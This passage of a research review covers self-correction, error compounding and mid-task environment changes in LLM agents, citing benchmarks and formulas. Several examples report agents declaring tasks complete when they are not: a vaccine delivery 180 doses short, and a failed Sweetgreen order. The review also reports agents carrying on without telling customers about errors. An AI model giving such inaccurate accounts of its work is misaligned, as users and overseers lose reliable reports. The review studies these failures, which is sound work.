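| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2 | 57.8 | 71.2 | 77.5 |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.8 | 53.8 | 75.7 | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 40.6 | 48.9 | 67.9 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 32.0 | 63.4 | 55.0 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.0 | 69.8 | 23.7 | 26.6 |
| Average of all ten | 31.9 | 61.4 | 49.4 | 57.3 |

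The stronger agents caught a smaller share of their wrong solutions than the weaker ones. This would make sense if strong models avoid the obvious mistakes and the remaining ones are harder to notice. The result partly supports Li's idea that stronger models make deeper errors. But Li expected such errors to be harder to fix, whereas the strong agents here repaired about three times as many of their caught errors as Qwen3.5-9B did.

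Accuracy rose by an average of 25.4 percentage points between the first complete solution and the final answer, and every agent gained at least 14.6 points. This is the best evidence so far that self-correction works. An official test scored both solutions, and both came from the same run, so an easy task can't explain the gain. These agents could run their programs and read the output, whereas most of the models in Huang and colleagues' experiments reviewed their answers with no new evidence and lost accuracy.

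There are two reasons to discount the gain somewhat. First, the judges marked the earliest complete attempt even if the agent considered it a draft, so some of the improvement is debugging that a programmer would consider part of writing the program. Second, the agents started from low accuracy, so they had many wrong solutions to fix and few right ones to break. Low starting accuracy can't explain the whole gain, though, since GPT-5.5 started at 49.2% and still gained 29 points.

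Multiplying each agent's share of wrong solutions by its rates of catching and repairing them gives an average gain of about 18.5 points, roughly seven points less than the actual gain. Luo and colleagues counted an error as caught only if it came up in the first round of checks, so the difference presumably came from later work, when agents fixed problems that their first check had missed.

### What a passed check is worth

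Correct solutions passed the agent's own check 90.25% of the time. But a user needs to know how likely a solution is to be right if it passed the check, which depends partly on how often the agent is right to begin with.

The checks caught 61.43% of wrong solutions, so they let through roughly 38.57%. (This ignores the few checks that gave no usable result.) If a share $a$ of first solutions is right, Bayes' rule gives

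$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.9025\,a}{0.9025\,a + 0.3857\,(1-a)}.$$

If an agent's first solution is right 30% of the time, then out of 100 solutions, 30 are right and about 27 of those pass the agent's check. About 27 of the 70 wrong solutions also pass, so a solution that passes has a 50% chance of being right. For an agent that starts at 70%, about 63 right solutions and only about 12 wrong ones pass, so a passing solution has about an 85% chance of being right. The check is equally good in both cases, but the weaker agent produces far more wrong solutions that can pass it.

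The measured average was close to the first case. Agents' first solutions were right 31.93% of the time, and 51.52% of the solutions that passed were right.

A pass multiplies the odds that a solution is right by 0.9025/0.3857, or about 2.3, which is only weak evidence. For a pass to raise the probability that an agent's solution is right from 30% to 95%, the check would have to catch about 98% of wrong solutions while still passing right ones at the current rate.

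A pass from a better agent is more likely to be right, though not quite as likely as the formula suggests. Before checking, 49.2% of GPT-5.5's solutions are right, so with the average rates, about 69% of those it passes should be right. The actual figure was 64.2%, because its checks caught fewer wrong solutions than average.

A failed check is weaker evidence of an error when the agent's first solutions are more often right. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time, largely because most first solutions were wrong. If checks flagged right and wrong solutions at the same average rates, a failed check would be correct about 94% of the time for an agent that gets 30% of its first solutions right, but only about 73% of the time for one that gets 70% right. The better agent would therefore face more false alarms for each real error, and each false alarm could lead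 it to change a working solution.

### Users' errors and the agent's own

Agents' checks may miss so much partly because agents usually write the checks themselves. If an agent has misread the task, its test will probably contain the same misreading. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied a related weakness in *Do LLMs Catch Their Own Mistakes?*, using conversations where an assistant calls software tools for a user. They planted errors, some made by the user and some by the assistant, in 968 dialogues covering ten domains and 88 tools.

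The 12 models in the study reliably identified the users' errors but struggled with the assistant's. Performance also dropped sharply when the models moved from diagnosing somebody else's conversation to detecting and repairing mistakes in their own. Part of that drop may be because repairing a mistake takes more work than diagnosing one. Users and assistants also make different kinds of errors, and a user's contradictory request may be easier to spot than a wrong value in a tool call. Still, the direction matches what Chen, Su and colleagues found when they moved a false claim from a model's own reasoning to a different label.

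An agent needs to catch its own mistakes more than it needs to catch its user's. A user can often notice and withdraw a mistaken request, but a wrong tool call may sit in the record of a long task where only the agent is likely to look.

### Newer models and silent errors

When agents in ReInBench visibly recognised an error and then resolved it, they had usually noticed it about one step after making it. Errors that produce a success message are a harder test, as when an agent switched on roaming for the wrong phone line. Dokme and colleagues collected errors that were still in place in the software. For a complete recovery, the agent had to correct the error, leave everything else intact and finish the task. In customer service, it also had to follow company policy, avoid false claims and tell the user what had gone wrong.

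GPT-6.1-sol, the best of the 12 models, managed this in 16% of cases without help and 27% with a repair plan. The next best, Gemma-4-31B, managed 3% and 12% on a larger set of errors. Without a plan, GPT-6.1-sol also told the simulated customer about the mistake in 74% of its customer-service runs. No other model did so in more than 6%, even after a notice that something had gone wrong, and the others mostly continued without acknowledging the error.

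These percentages understate how often agents recovered from fixable errors, because they include errors that had no remedy. Of the 129 errors, Dokme and colleagues proved that 15 were impossible to fix and could find no fix for another 57. Where they had shown that a fix existed, in customer service and the scripted application tasks, the best model completed 54% of recoveries with a plan. Twelve of the 57 fixable errors were never corrected by any model. Most agents were continuing from another model's mistake, so the rates may differ when a model has to fix its own.

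In *CUA-Recovery*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested recovery on longer desktop tasks that spanned several applications. They collected 619 failed runs by six agents, including GPT 5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi-K3, and traced each failure to its root cause. They then restored the computer to its state when the root cause occurred, or up to 25 steps later, and had agents take over without warning them that anything was wrong. This gave 2,250 test states.

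No agent noticed more than 44.0% of the errors at any takeover point. Even with three attempts at each state, no agent finished more than 25.5% of the tasks. Being able to do the work did not guarantee that an agent would notice mistakes. Kimi-K3 could solve 66.9% of the tasks in a related benchmark from a clean start, but it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors in its own failed runs.

In ReInBench, by contrast, agents resolved more than half of their desktop errors, typically within two steps. The results differ because Hu and colleagues studied only failed runs and defined the root cause as the earliest wrong action that the agent never undid. Their test therefore excluded every error that an agent quickly repaired, and the remaining errors were the kind that agents tend to miss. Planning and perception errors, such as choosing a record from the wrong year, accounted for 57.3% of the root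 causes. The median error became visible only 17 steps after the agent made it. The harness kept only the 20 most recent screenshots, so some errors surfaced after the screenshot of the original mistake had been dropped.

In one of these runs, a user asked for his usual order from the restaurant chain Sweetgreen. Kimi-K3 failed to open the order history at step 3 and based its later steps on that mistake. The error became apparent at step 43, when the agent reported that it had finished the task.

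Errors become harder to recover from the longer they go uncorrected. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu et al., 2026) measured this on shorter desktop tasks with somewhat older models. Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55.1% of the tasks when it took over immediately after a mistake, but only 33.5% when it took over five steps later. GPT 5.1's completion rate fell from 23.4% to 11.2% with the same delay.

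GPT 5.1's low scores seem to come mostly from a lack of precision in carrying out repairs with the mouse, rather than from a failure to notice errors. When the researchers paired it with Jedi-7B, a small model that works out where on the screen to click, its success rate immediately after a mistake rose to 55.8%, while its rate of noticing errors barely moved, from 33.9% to 34.6%. But the pair's success rate fell to 29.1% after a delay of five steps. Bu and colleagues suggest that by then the software has drifted further from the goal, and that the agent's own record of the steps since the mistake misleads its next decisions.

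## Why do small errors compound over a long task?

An agent that rarely makes mistakes and fixes many of them can still fail most of its long tasks, because every extra step is another chance to make an error it never fixes. These chances add up quickly even when errors are independent, and in LLM agents one error often makes the next more likely.

### The arithmetic of many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, never corrects itself, and fails the task if it gets any step wrong. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is then $p^t$. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the horizon length, the number of steps at which the chance of success drops to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^t = s$ and taking logarithms gives

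$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

For $s = 0.5$, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, and one with 99.9% accuracy has a horizon of about 693. A test of single steps would show little difference between the two agents, even though the second has a horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues argue that short benchmarks can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

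A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most work. By the same formula, the agent that completes 693 steps half the time can complete only about 223 with 80% reliability, and about 10 with 99% reliability.

Now suppose the agent repairs each error with probability $r$ before it ruins the task. Only unrepaired errors are fatal, so the chance of a fatal error at each step is $(1-p)(1-r)$, and the horizon becomes

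$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln\left(1-(1-p)(1-r)\right)}.$$

With $p = 0.99$ and $r = 0.55$, the fatal rate is 0.45% per step and the horizon rises from 69 steps to about 154. When errors are rare, correction multiplies the horizon by roughly $1/(1-r)$. The same increase in $r$ therefore lengthens the horizon more when $r$ is already high. For example, going from 90% to 95% of errors repaired doubles the horizon.

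An unfamiliar environment can cause an agent to make more errors and make those errors harder to repair. The table shows the effect of tripling the error rate and lowering the repair rate to 33%, first separately and then together.

| Situation | Errors per step (%) | Errors repaired (%) | Fatal errors per step (%) | Horizon at 50% success (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no correction | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 69 |
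| Familiar, with correction | 1 | 55 | 0.45 | 154 |
| More errors only | 3 | 55 | 1.35 | 51 |
| Worse repair only | 1 | 33 | 0.67 | 103 |
| More errors and worse repair | 3 | 33 | 2.01 | 34 |

With both changes, the agent has a shorter horizon than it would have in the familiar environment with no self-correction at all.

These figures are illustrative. The repair rates are close to those Duan and colleagues measured on the desktop and the web, but the error rates are invented, and the web runs did not test unfamiliarity. The calculation also assumes that $p$ and $r$ stay constant and that each step is independent of the ones before it.

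### Do real agents fail at a constant rate?

The best-known data on long tasks come from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and measures task length by how long a skilled person takes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a constant chance of failure per minute of human working time fitted METR's results well. Each agent would then have a half-life, so one that completes half of all one-hour tasks should complete a quarter of all two-hour tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed half of the tasks that took people 59 minutes. At a constant failure rate, it should complete 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes, and METR's estimate for that success rate was 15 minutes.

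Ord took the fit of a constant failure rate to the data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all go right, and that agents of the time were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. But later analyses found that success falls more slowly with task length than it would if the failure rate were constant, and in 2026 Ord concluded that the rate probably declines as a task goes on.

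Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that the data can't support this conclusion either, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half carry a 10% risk. An agent would complete 63% of the ten-minute tasks. If all tasks shared a single constant failure rate, it should complete 39% of the twenty-minute tasks, but it would actually complete 47%, because it would still complete most of the easy ones. The failure rate would seem to decline with time even though it is constant within every task.

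Zhao's solution is to compare repeated attempts at one task with single attempts at a longer one. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a comparable two-hour task. If the two successes are more likely, the average failure rate must be higher in the longer task. Zhao found this pattern for five frontier models in an earlier release of METR's data, which suggests that the failure rate does not decline and may rise. In a newer release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. The method also assumes that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued for another hour. METR's data can't confirm this, so testing it requires experiments that vary the length of one task.

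### Mistakes that lead to unfamiliar situations

Research on robots and games had already identified one reason a failure rate might rise. In imitation learning, a model learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings, much as some LLM agents learn from transcripts of successful runs. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that once the model acts for itself, its actions determine which situations it meets next.

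A model that learns to drive from recordings of a good driver gets few examples of steering back from the edge of the road, because the driver stays near the middle. If the model drifts to the edge, it is in a situation it has hardly trained on, so it is more likely to make another mistake.

Suppose the model errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in the situations the expert met, and a task has $T$ steps. In the worst case, a first mistake at step $t$ makes that step and all the later ones wrong, a total of $T-t+1$. Adding this up over every step at which the first mistake could happen gives at most

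$$\varepsilon\left(T + (T-1) + \cdots + 1\right) = \frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

wrong steps on average. The total grows with the square of the task's length. The general bound, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate, is an extra cost of at most $T^2\varepsilon$, and some problems really do show quadratic growth.

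In the worst case, every step after a model's first mistake is also wrong. With a 0.1% chance of error at each step, the model would then average about 4.9 wrong steps in a 100-step task and 18.8 in a 200-step task. If it recovered immediately after every mistake, the averages would be only 0.1 and 0.2.

Quadratic growth therefore depends on the model being unable to recover. Ross and colleagues proved that the cost grows only in proportion to $T$ if the model trains on the situations its own actions lead to, with the expert showing what to do there, and if a single mistake adds no more than a fixed amount to the cost of the rest of the task. Software often satisfies the second condition, since an agent can usually reopen a page it closed by accident, but some actions, such as sending an email, are irreversible.

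Later theory suggests the bound is less of a concern for language models. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) showed that the growth of errors depends on the training objective. Language models usually train with logarithmic loss, which penalises a model more the less probability it gave the expert's action. With this loss, and the same parameters used at every step, the reward lost by copying an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation need only grow in proportion to $T$. If the total reward has a fixed maximum, such as one point for finishing the task, the guarantee doesn't depend on the task's length.

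These guarantees assume that the model can match the expert exactly and that it works in the same environment as the expert. An agent on a redesigned website violates the second assumption before it makes any mistakes. The quadratic bound is best read as a worst case, and it doesn't predict how quickly a particular agent will go wrong.

### Models that continue their own mistakes

An LLM agent also rereads its own trajectory before every step, so an error can affect its later decisions even if the environment hasn't changed. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned every word a value between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word, looked up its value and added that value to a running total.

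Almost all the models got the first turn right nearly every time. But Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models in this test, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of its runs to include a mistake.

The accuracy of individual turns also fell as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model properly added the new value to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong. The decline therefore came from new mistakes, which could have been caused by the growing length of the text or by the mistakes already in it.

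To test whether a model's earlier errors lead to later ones, the researchers replaced its previous answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors and compared accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy fell somewhat even when the history had no errors, so length played a part, but accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. A model makes more errors when its context already contains its own errors, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

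Larger models stayed more accurate over long tasks, but they were no better at handling earlier errors. DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but their accuracy fell as the researchers added errors. This may be because language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and a record full of wrong answers is likely to continue with another. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar pattern in long written answers, where changing the correctness of the earlier part affected the accuracy of the rest, and length had a separate effect.

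It is less clear how often self-conditioning makes real agents fail. Sinha and colleagues searched annotated failures from three agent benchmarks for similar behavior, in which an agent repeated earlier mistakes or misjudged its progress because of them. They estimated that this occurred in roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, which tests general assistants, 33% on the shopping site WebShop and 48% in ALFWorld's household chores. These estimates are rough, since an agent can also repeat a mistake because it doesn't know what else to do.

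### Carrying a wrong value forward

An early error can ruin a long task even if the model makes no further mistakes. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, October 2026) showed this with a 400-step bookkeeping task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning turned off, received one record at a time and had to write down how many it had processed, a code, a simple sum and a copied token, and flag any repeated records.

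The model never miscounted in 8,000 steps when its past answers were left unchanged. Serval then changed one of the model's past answers to make the count ten too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. Each new count was correctly one more than the last, so a measure like Sinha and colleagues' turn accuracy would have scored these steps as correct. The instructions told the model to keep counting from its previous answer, so the test shows how an error persists but not that the model reasoned badly.

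When Serval put a reminder of the true count before every message, all 20 runs returned to the correct number within two steps. A single reminder was less reliable in a separate test, where irrelevant text before each message caused the model to miscount and Serval corrected it once, after its first mistake. Of 15 runs, four stayed correct to the end, four recovered for a while and then relapsed, five never recovered, one recovered only briefly, and one ended too soon to judge. The reminders came from a program that had the right answer, and an agent in real software would need another source for it.

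Serval also tested whether the model became less reliable over time. The model's rate of first errors in recognising repeated records rose from 0.19% to 1.1% per step after step 200. But the hardest repeats, 150 or 300 records apart, came mostly or entirely in the second half, and the model missed no more of the repeats 5 or 40 records apart than it had earlier. It did mistake new records for repeats more often later on, so harder questions don't explain the whole increase. Still, the overall error rate exaggerates how much the model deteriorated.

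### Do reasoning models escape?

Reasoning removed self-conditioning in Sinha and colleagues' experiment. When the Qwen3 models reasoned before answering, their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even if every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The models' reasoning didn't refer back to their previous answers. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained the models to pursue the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the past may have influenced them less because their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context.

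Asking a model to check its work was less effective. Gemma3 models that rechecked the total at every turn did better at first, but the checks filled their context and their accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved, and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Showing a non-reasoning model only its most recent turns helped, but this works only when the task doesn't depend on earlier turns.

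Reasoning models are less resistant when they have to engage with the faulty material. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions and told them to verify each solution before writing their own. Most did worse than when they were given only the problem. On ten hard problems from the 2024 AIME, one wrong solution lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy from 65.0% to 41.3% and gpt-oss-20b's from 51.9% to 17.5%. GPT-5's accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 88.1% on these problems, and from 87.5% to 81.7% on a set from 2025.

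Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not remove the effect. In a number puzzle where Cheng and colleagues could compare the structure of solutions, new attempts stayed closer to the faulty solution than attempts made without seeing it, even with the warning. This isn't quite self-conditioning, because the wrong solutions came from a few strong open-weight models and often not from the model under test. But an agent faces a similar situation when its attempt to fix a program fails and it has to try again with the failed attempt still in its context.

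Errors can also persist within a single stretch of reasoning. *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (Liao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found that final accuracy on AIME problems dropped by 40% when a model's first line of reasoning pointed to a wrong answer. Problem difficulty could explain part of this drop, since hard problems cause both bad starts and wrong final answers, but accuracy still dropped by 33% on the easiest third of the difficulty scale. The researchers then took reasoning that led to the correct answer and changed only the final number. Qwen3-8B reached the right answer 71.4% of the time from the correct version and 37.0% from the altered one. Some of that gap reflects the loss of a hint, since the correct version practically gave the answer away. Both this study and the one by Sinha and colleagues used models from 2025, and GPT-5's small losses suggest that stronger models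 may resist early errors better.

### When the error is also in the software

If errors in the context cause more errors, deleting them may help, but it doesn't undo any changes an agent's mistakes have made to files or databases. Deletion could do no harm in the running-sum task because nothing existed outside the text.

Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this at 319 points where an agent had just entered a wrong value in a planning task. They restored the software to each point, edited the agent's history and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue. The models got 66% of the next few entries right when a note identified the mistake and gave the right value, compared with 51% when the note contained no useful information. The models got only 44% right when the researchers rewrote the history to show the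 agent entering the right value, compared with 50% when they left it unchanged.

Both edits contained the correct value, but only the note showed that the software still needed fixing. That probably explains much of the difference, although the edits also differed in their position and apparent author. A second experiment, in AppWorld, supports this explanation. When a database change hadn't happened, agents completed 45% of tasks if they saw an error message and 28% if they saw a message that the change had succeeded. When the change had happened, the success message raised the share from 38% to 49%. Agents may make more mistakes after seeing an accurate record of an earlier one, but a false record of success can leave them with no reason to look for the damage.

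### Agents that build on their own code

In programming, an agent's later work often depends on its earlier work. In *FEATUREARC* (October 2026), Wang, Wu and colleagues had ten coding agents develop software features in stages. The 73 features came from the histories of real projects and had 2 to 10 stages each. For one feature, the agent first writes a function that starts a job, next writes a function that calls the first and waits for the job to finish, and finally adds support for files. If the first function is faulty, the second may fail even if the agent has written it well.

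Each agent worked in a single session and had to keep building on its own code, even after failing a stage. It could run its own tests, but it never learned whether it had passed the researchers' hidden tests. The agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time, but their finished code passed the tests for the whole feature only 28.5% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, the best of them, fell from 83.6% to 49.3%.

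The agents' next piece of new functionality passed its tests in 70.2% of cases after a successful stage, but in only 22.6% after a failed one. Three models read the trajectories and judged that defects left over from earlier stages contributed to 72.9% of later failures. A researcher who labelled a sample without seeing the models' answers agreed with them in all 90 comparable cases. Of the runs whose new functionality passed at the end, only 3.3% had damaged the project's existing behaviour.

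In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error. They noticed it in only 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those, a repair rate of about 3.5% per stage, far below the 55% in the worked example. The comparison is harsh, because these errors had already survived whatever checks the agent ran when it made them. But the agents did little to find them later. Claude Opus 5.5 spent about 15% of its tool calls on testing after both failed and successful stages, with a difference of only 0.3 percentage points.

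Only 14 of the 525 runs with at least one failed stage ended with a working feature. This lack of recovery explains the low overall success rate better than the drop to 22.6% does. Further failures make the code worse, but the feature is already broken after the first one unless the agent goes back and repairs it.

### How much of this is task difficulty?

Some features are harder than others, so an agent that fails one stage of a hard feature will probably fail the next, even if the first failure did not contribute to the second. To control for this, Wang and colleagues compared agents on the same stage of the same feature. Across the 109 stages that some agents had reached after a success and others after a failure, the pass rate was 72.6% after a success and 29.0% after a failure. That gap of 43.6 percentage points is close to the 47.6 points in the full data, so differences in difficulty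 between stages explain little of the gap.

Differences between agents could explain some of the remaining gap, because stronger agents are more likely to pass both the previous stage and the next. But the gap also appears within every agent's own results, so these differences can't explain all of it. Neither comparison rules out that a particular agent is bad at a particular feature, for instance because it misunderstood what the user wants. Such an agent would fail several stages in a row without one failure causing the next. A more decisive test would be to give the same agent correct code for the earlier stages and measure how often it then passes the later one.

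Length alone seems to matter less. Among runs that had passed every stage so far, the pass rate at later stages stayed between 66.6% and 77.7%, with no downward trend. Weaker agents and harder features drop out along the way, which could hide some decline. The amount of text the agents had to track also made only a modest difference. After a series of successful stages, they passed 75.0% of the time when the specifications so far totalled 1,500 to 3,000 words, and 68.6% of the time when they totalled at least 8,000.

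Difficulty probably matters more when comparing short features with long ones. If agents pass 62.7% of first stages and about 70% of each later stage, they should complete 44% of two-stage features and 15% of five-stage ones. They actually completed 44.4% of two-stage features, but only 1.5% of those with five or more stages, or two successful runs. Since the pass rate didn't fall from stage to stage in runs that were still intact, the longest features were probably harder from the start. Zhao identified the same problem in METR's data.

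## What happens when the environment changes in the middle of a task?

An agent can do everything right and still fail if the software changes while it works. If the last seat on its chosen flight sells, as in the earlier example, the agent has to notice, work out which parts of its plan depended on that flight, replace them, and check that the new plan still meets the user's request.

### How much of the plan to replace

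Once the agent knows that the seat has gone, it can repair the plan, make a new one, or give up and tell the user. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, treats the choice as a comparison of costs. Repairing beats replanning when

$$c_R + \Delta + \sigma D_R < c_P + \sigma D_P.$$

Here $c_R$ and $c_P$ are the effort needed to work out the repair and the new plan, and $\Delta$ is how much worse the repaired plan is than the best new one. $D_R$ and $D_P$ are the numbers of actions each option changes, and $\sigma$ is the disruption to other people from each changed action. A different flight may be no trouble for the agent, but the traveller's colleagues may have arranged a meeting around the old one. If handing the task back to the user is worth more than either option, the agent should do that instead.

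The damage depends on how the steps are connected. If one randomly chosen step breaks, the agent has to recheck an average of $1 + R/n$ steps, where $n$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the number of pairs in which one step depends on the other, directly or indirectly. In a chain of six bookings where each depends on the one before, $R$ is 15 and the agent has to recheck 3.5 steps on average. If the six bookings are independent, it only has to recheck the broken one.

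*Replan, Repair, or Edit?* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared repair with replanning on 500 travel itineraries, each disrupted by the loss of a flight, hotel or attraction. One system used Gemini 3.8 Flash and a constraint solver to build a new itinerary from scratch. Another repaired the old itinerary without a language model. The replanning system handled 97.0% of the cases correctly and the repair system 96.8%, including cases where the correct response was to recognise that no valid itinerary existed. On average, across the 346 itineraries that both systems fixed, replanning changed 6.8 parts and repair changed one. The replanning system had no instruction to stay close to the old itinerary, so some of its changes were probably unnecessary. By Tewari's formula, if both options took the same effort, the repaired itinerary would be better unless its quality was lower by more than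 5.8 times the cost of changing one booking.

These systems received a description of the disruption, whereas an agent in live software has to decide for itself when to reconsider its plan. Replanning constantly is wasteful. In *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination* (2026), an agent working with a partner replanned only when the partner's behaviour contradicted its beliefs. In one setting, it replanned twice per episode and earned a reward of 1,533, while a version that replanned every ten steps did so 43 times and earned 1,490.

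### Tasks that change halfway through

*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find and handle such changes on their own. The benchmark, released in May 2026, has 227 tasks in simulated business software. Each task contains a hidden trigger that changes the data or the available tools when a certain condition holds. In one example, an agent ships insulin to a clinic, and the clinic shortens its opening hours after the vehicle has left. The agent then has to look up the new hours and send a faster vehicle by a direct route. A separate program checked that each change defeated a plan made without knowledge of it.

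In 30 of the tasks, the change makes the goal impossible, and the agent passes if it recognises this and tells the user. The table shows the percentages of tasks passed for five of the models.

| Model | Easy | Medium | Hard | Impossible | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.78 | 31.34 | 23.73 | 52.22 | 35.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.91 | 29.85 | 24.29 | 52.22 | 34.51 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37.56 | 30.35 | 21.47 | 52.22 | 33.19 |
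| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36.62 | 27.86 | 15.82 | 63.33 | 32.16 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 19.72 | 13.43 | 7.34 | 6.67 | 12.92 |

Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, less than one percentage point ahead of GPT-5.4. The high scores on impossible tasks are hard to interpret, because an agent that gave up on everything would pass all 30 of them and score 13.2% overall. A better measure of judgement would also count how often each model gave up on a task it could have finished.

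Some of the tasks would be difficult anyway, so these scores don't show how much harm the changes did. Hui and colleagues therefore removed the triggers and ran four models on the static versions. All four did worse when the environment changed, and they ranked in a different order, so a model's score in a static environment is a poor guide to how well it adapts. The paper shows the size of the gap only in a chart, without exact figures.

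Scores also depended on the kind of change. Every model did fairly well when a resource simply moved, as when rental cars left a residential area at peak demand. Scores dropped sharply when one failure caused others, such as a hub outage that disrupted stock at regional warehouses. This fits Tewari's analysis, in which a broken step does more damage the more steps depend on it.

### Stale state, wrong causes and missing checks

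Hui and colleagues compared successful and failed trajectories and found three recurring types of failure. They give an example of each but don't report how often each occurred.

In stale-state execution, the agent keeps following a plan that no longer fits the environment. One example offered for this is better evidence of an agent ignoring what it is told. The agent has to start irrigating part of a farm at 07:00 and assumes that an irrigation schedule exists. It looks the schedule up, is told there is none, and then tries more than 20 other names for it when it could have created one. Nothing on the farm changes in the trajectory, and the schedule may never have existed. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) provides clearer evidence of stale-state execution. Its experiments interrupted web agents partway through a task to add to, revise or withdraw part of the request, and even capable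 agents often carried on with their old assumptions.

An agent can also notice that something has gone wrong but mistake the cause. In Hui and colleagues' example, an agent is booking a trip from Shanghai to Paris through Amsterdam when a new rule bars the passenger from changing planes there without a visa. The booking system replies that the passenger is ineligible for this route. The agent treats this as a formatting error and retypes the passenger's number in different ways. It then suspects a temporary fault, confirms that the flight still has seats and tries again. Finally it switches to a connection through Frankfurt, where the same rule applies. Hui and colleagues suggest Istanbul or Doha, but the user had asked for a layover in Amsterdam, so the agent should arguably have asked the user before changing the route.

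The third type of failure comes after a sensible response to the change. For example, an agent has to deliver 500 vaccine doses to a clinic by 15:00. A cooling failure at the main warehouse cancels the delivery, so the agent reserves and dispatches the 320 doses held at a second warehouse. The software confirms the dispatch, and the agent reports that the task is complete. The clinic is still 180 doses short, although a third warehouse has 200. The agent noticed the change, identified its cause and found a workable alternative, but it never compared the result with the original request.

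### Faults with and without an error message

An error message makes a change much easier to handle. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Tools Fail* by making tools fail at chosen points in 400 tasks. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned data that looked normal but was wrong, such as a negative stock count. Some faults cleared after one call, so the agent only had to try again. Others were permanent, so the agent had to find another way to do the task, or stop if there was none.

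The table shows the average recovery rate for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, when their prompt included a warning that tools might fail.

| | Error message (%) | Wrong data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Fault clears after one call | 81 | 28 |
| Fault is permanent | 38 | 18 |

The agents had difficulty both noticing the fault and replanning. Their recovery rate was 81% when they received an error message and only had to try again. It fell to 38% when they received an error message but had to find another route or stop, and to 28% when trying again was enough but they received wrong data instead of an error message.

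The warning helped some models far more than others. When tools returned wrong data once, it raised the share of tasks Gemini 3.1 Pro finished from 6.75% to 43.25%, but left MiniMax-M2.7's at about 9%. Gemini could evidently handle many of these faults once it had reason to suspect them, but the prompt also described ways to recover, which may explain part of the gain. Even with the warning, Gemini finished far fewer tasks than the 71.25% it finished when all the tools worked.

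### The same website with and without a change

*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, September 2026) measures the damage more precisely. The researchers built seven websites, including a shop, an email service and a patient portal, and had agents attempt 519 tasks on both the normal site and an altered one. The instructions and success conditions were the same on both.

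The alterations took four forms:

- The site's content could include misleading material, such as near-identical products or a phishing email.
- The stored data could have scrambled dates or a hidden record that the agent needed.
- The server could respond slowly, return an error or old data, or report a change that it had not made.
- The page could ignore a click or cover a button.

Changes to the content and stored data were in place before the agent started, so the experiment covers unexpected conditions in general as well as changes during a task. The agent passed a task only if the site's stored data ended up exactly as required.

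| Agent | Normal site (%) | Altered site (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 44.5 | 27.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2 | 42.6 | 20.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3 | 35.1 | 26.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5 | 31.6 | 22.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3 | 28.1 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 33.1 | 15.2 | 17.9 |

On average, agents failed 49.4% of the tasks on the altered site that they had passed on the normal one. Some of those failures would have happened anyway, because agents don't pass the same tasks every time. But the same variation should also lead agents to pass some tasks on the altered site that they failed on the normal one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on only about 2.5% of tasks. The alterations therefore seem to have caused most of its drop.

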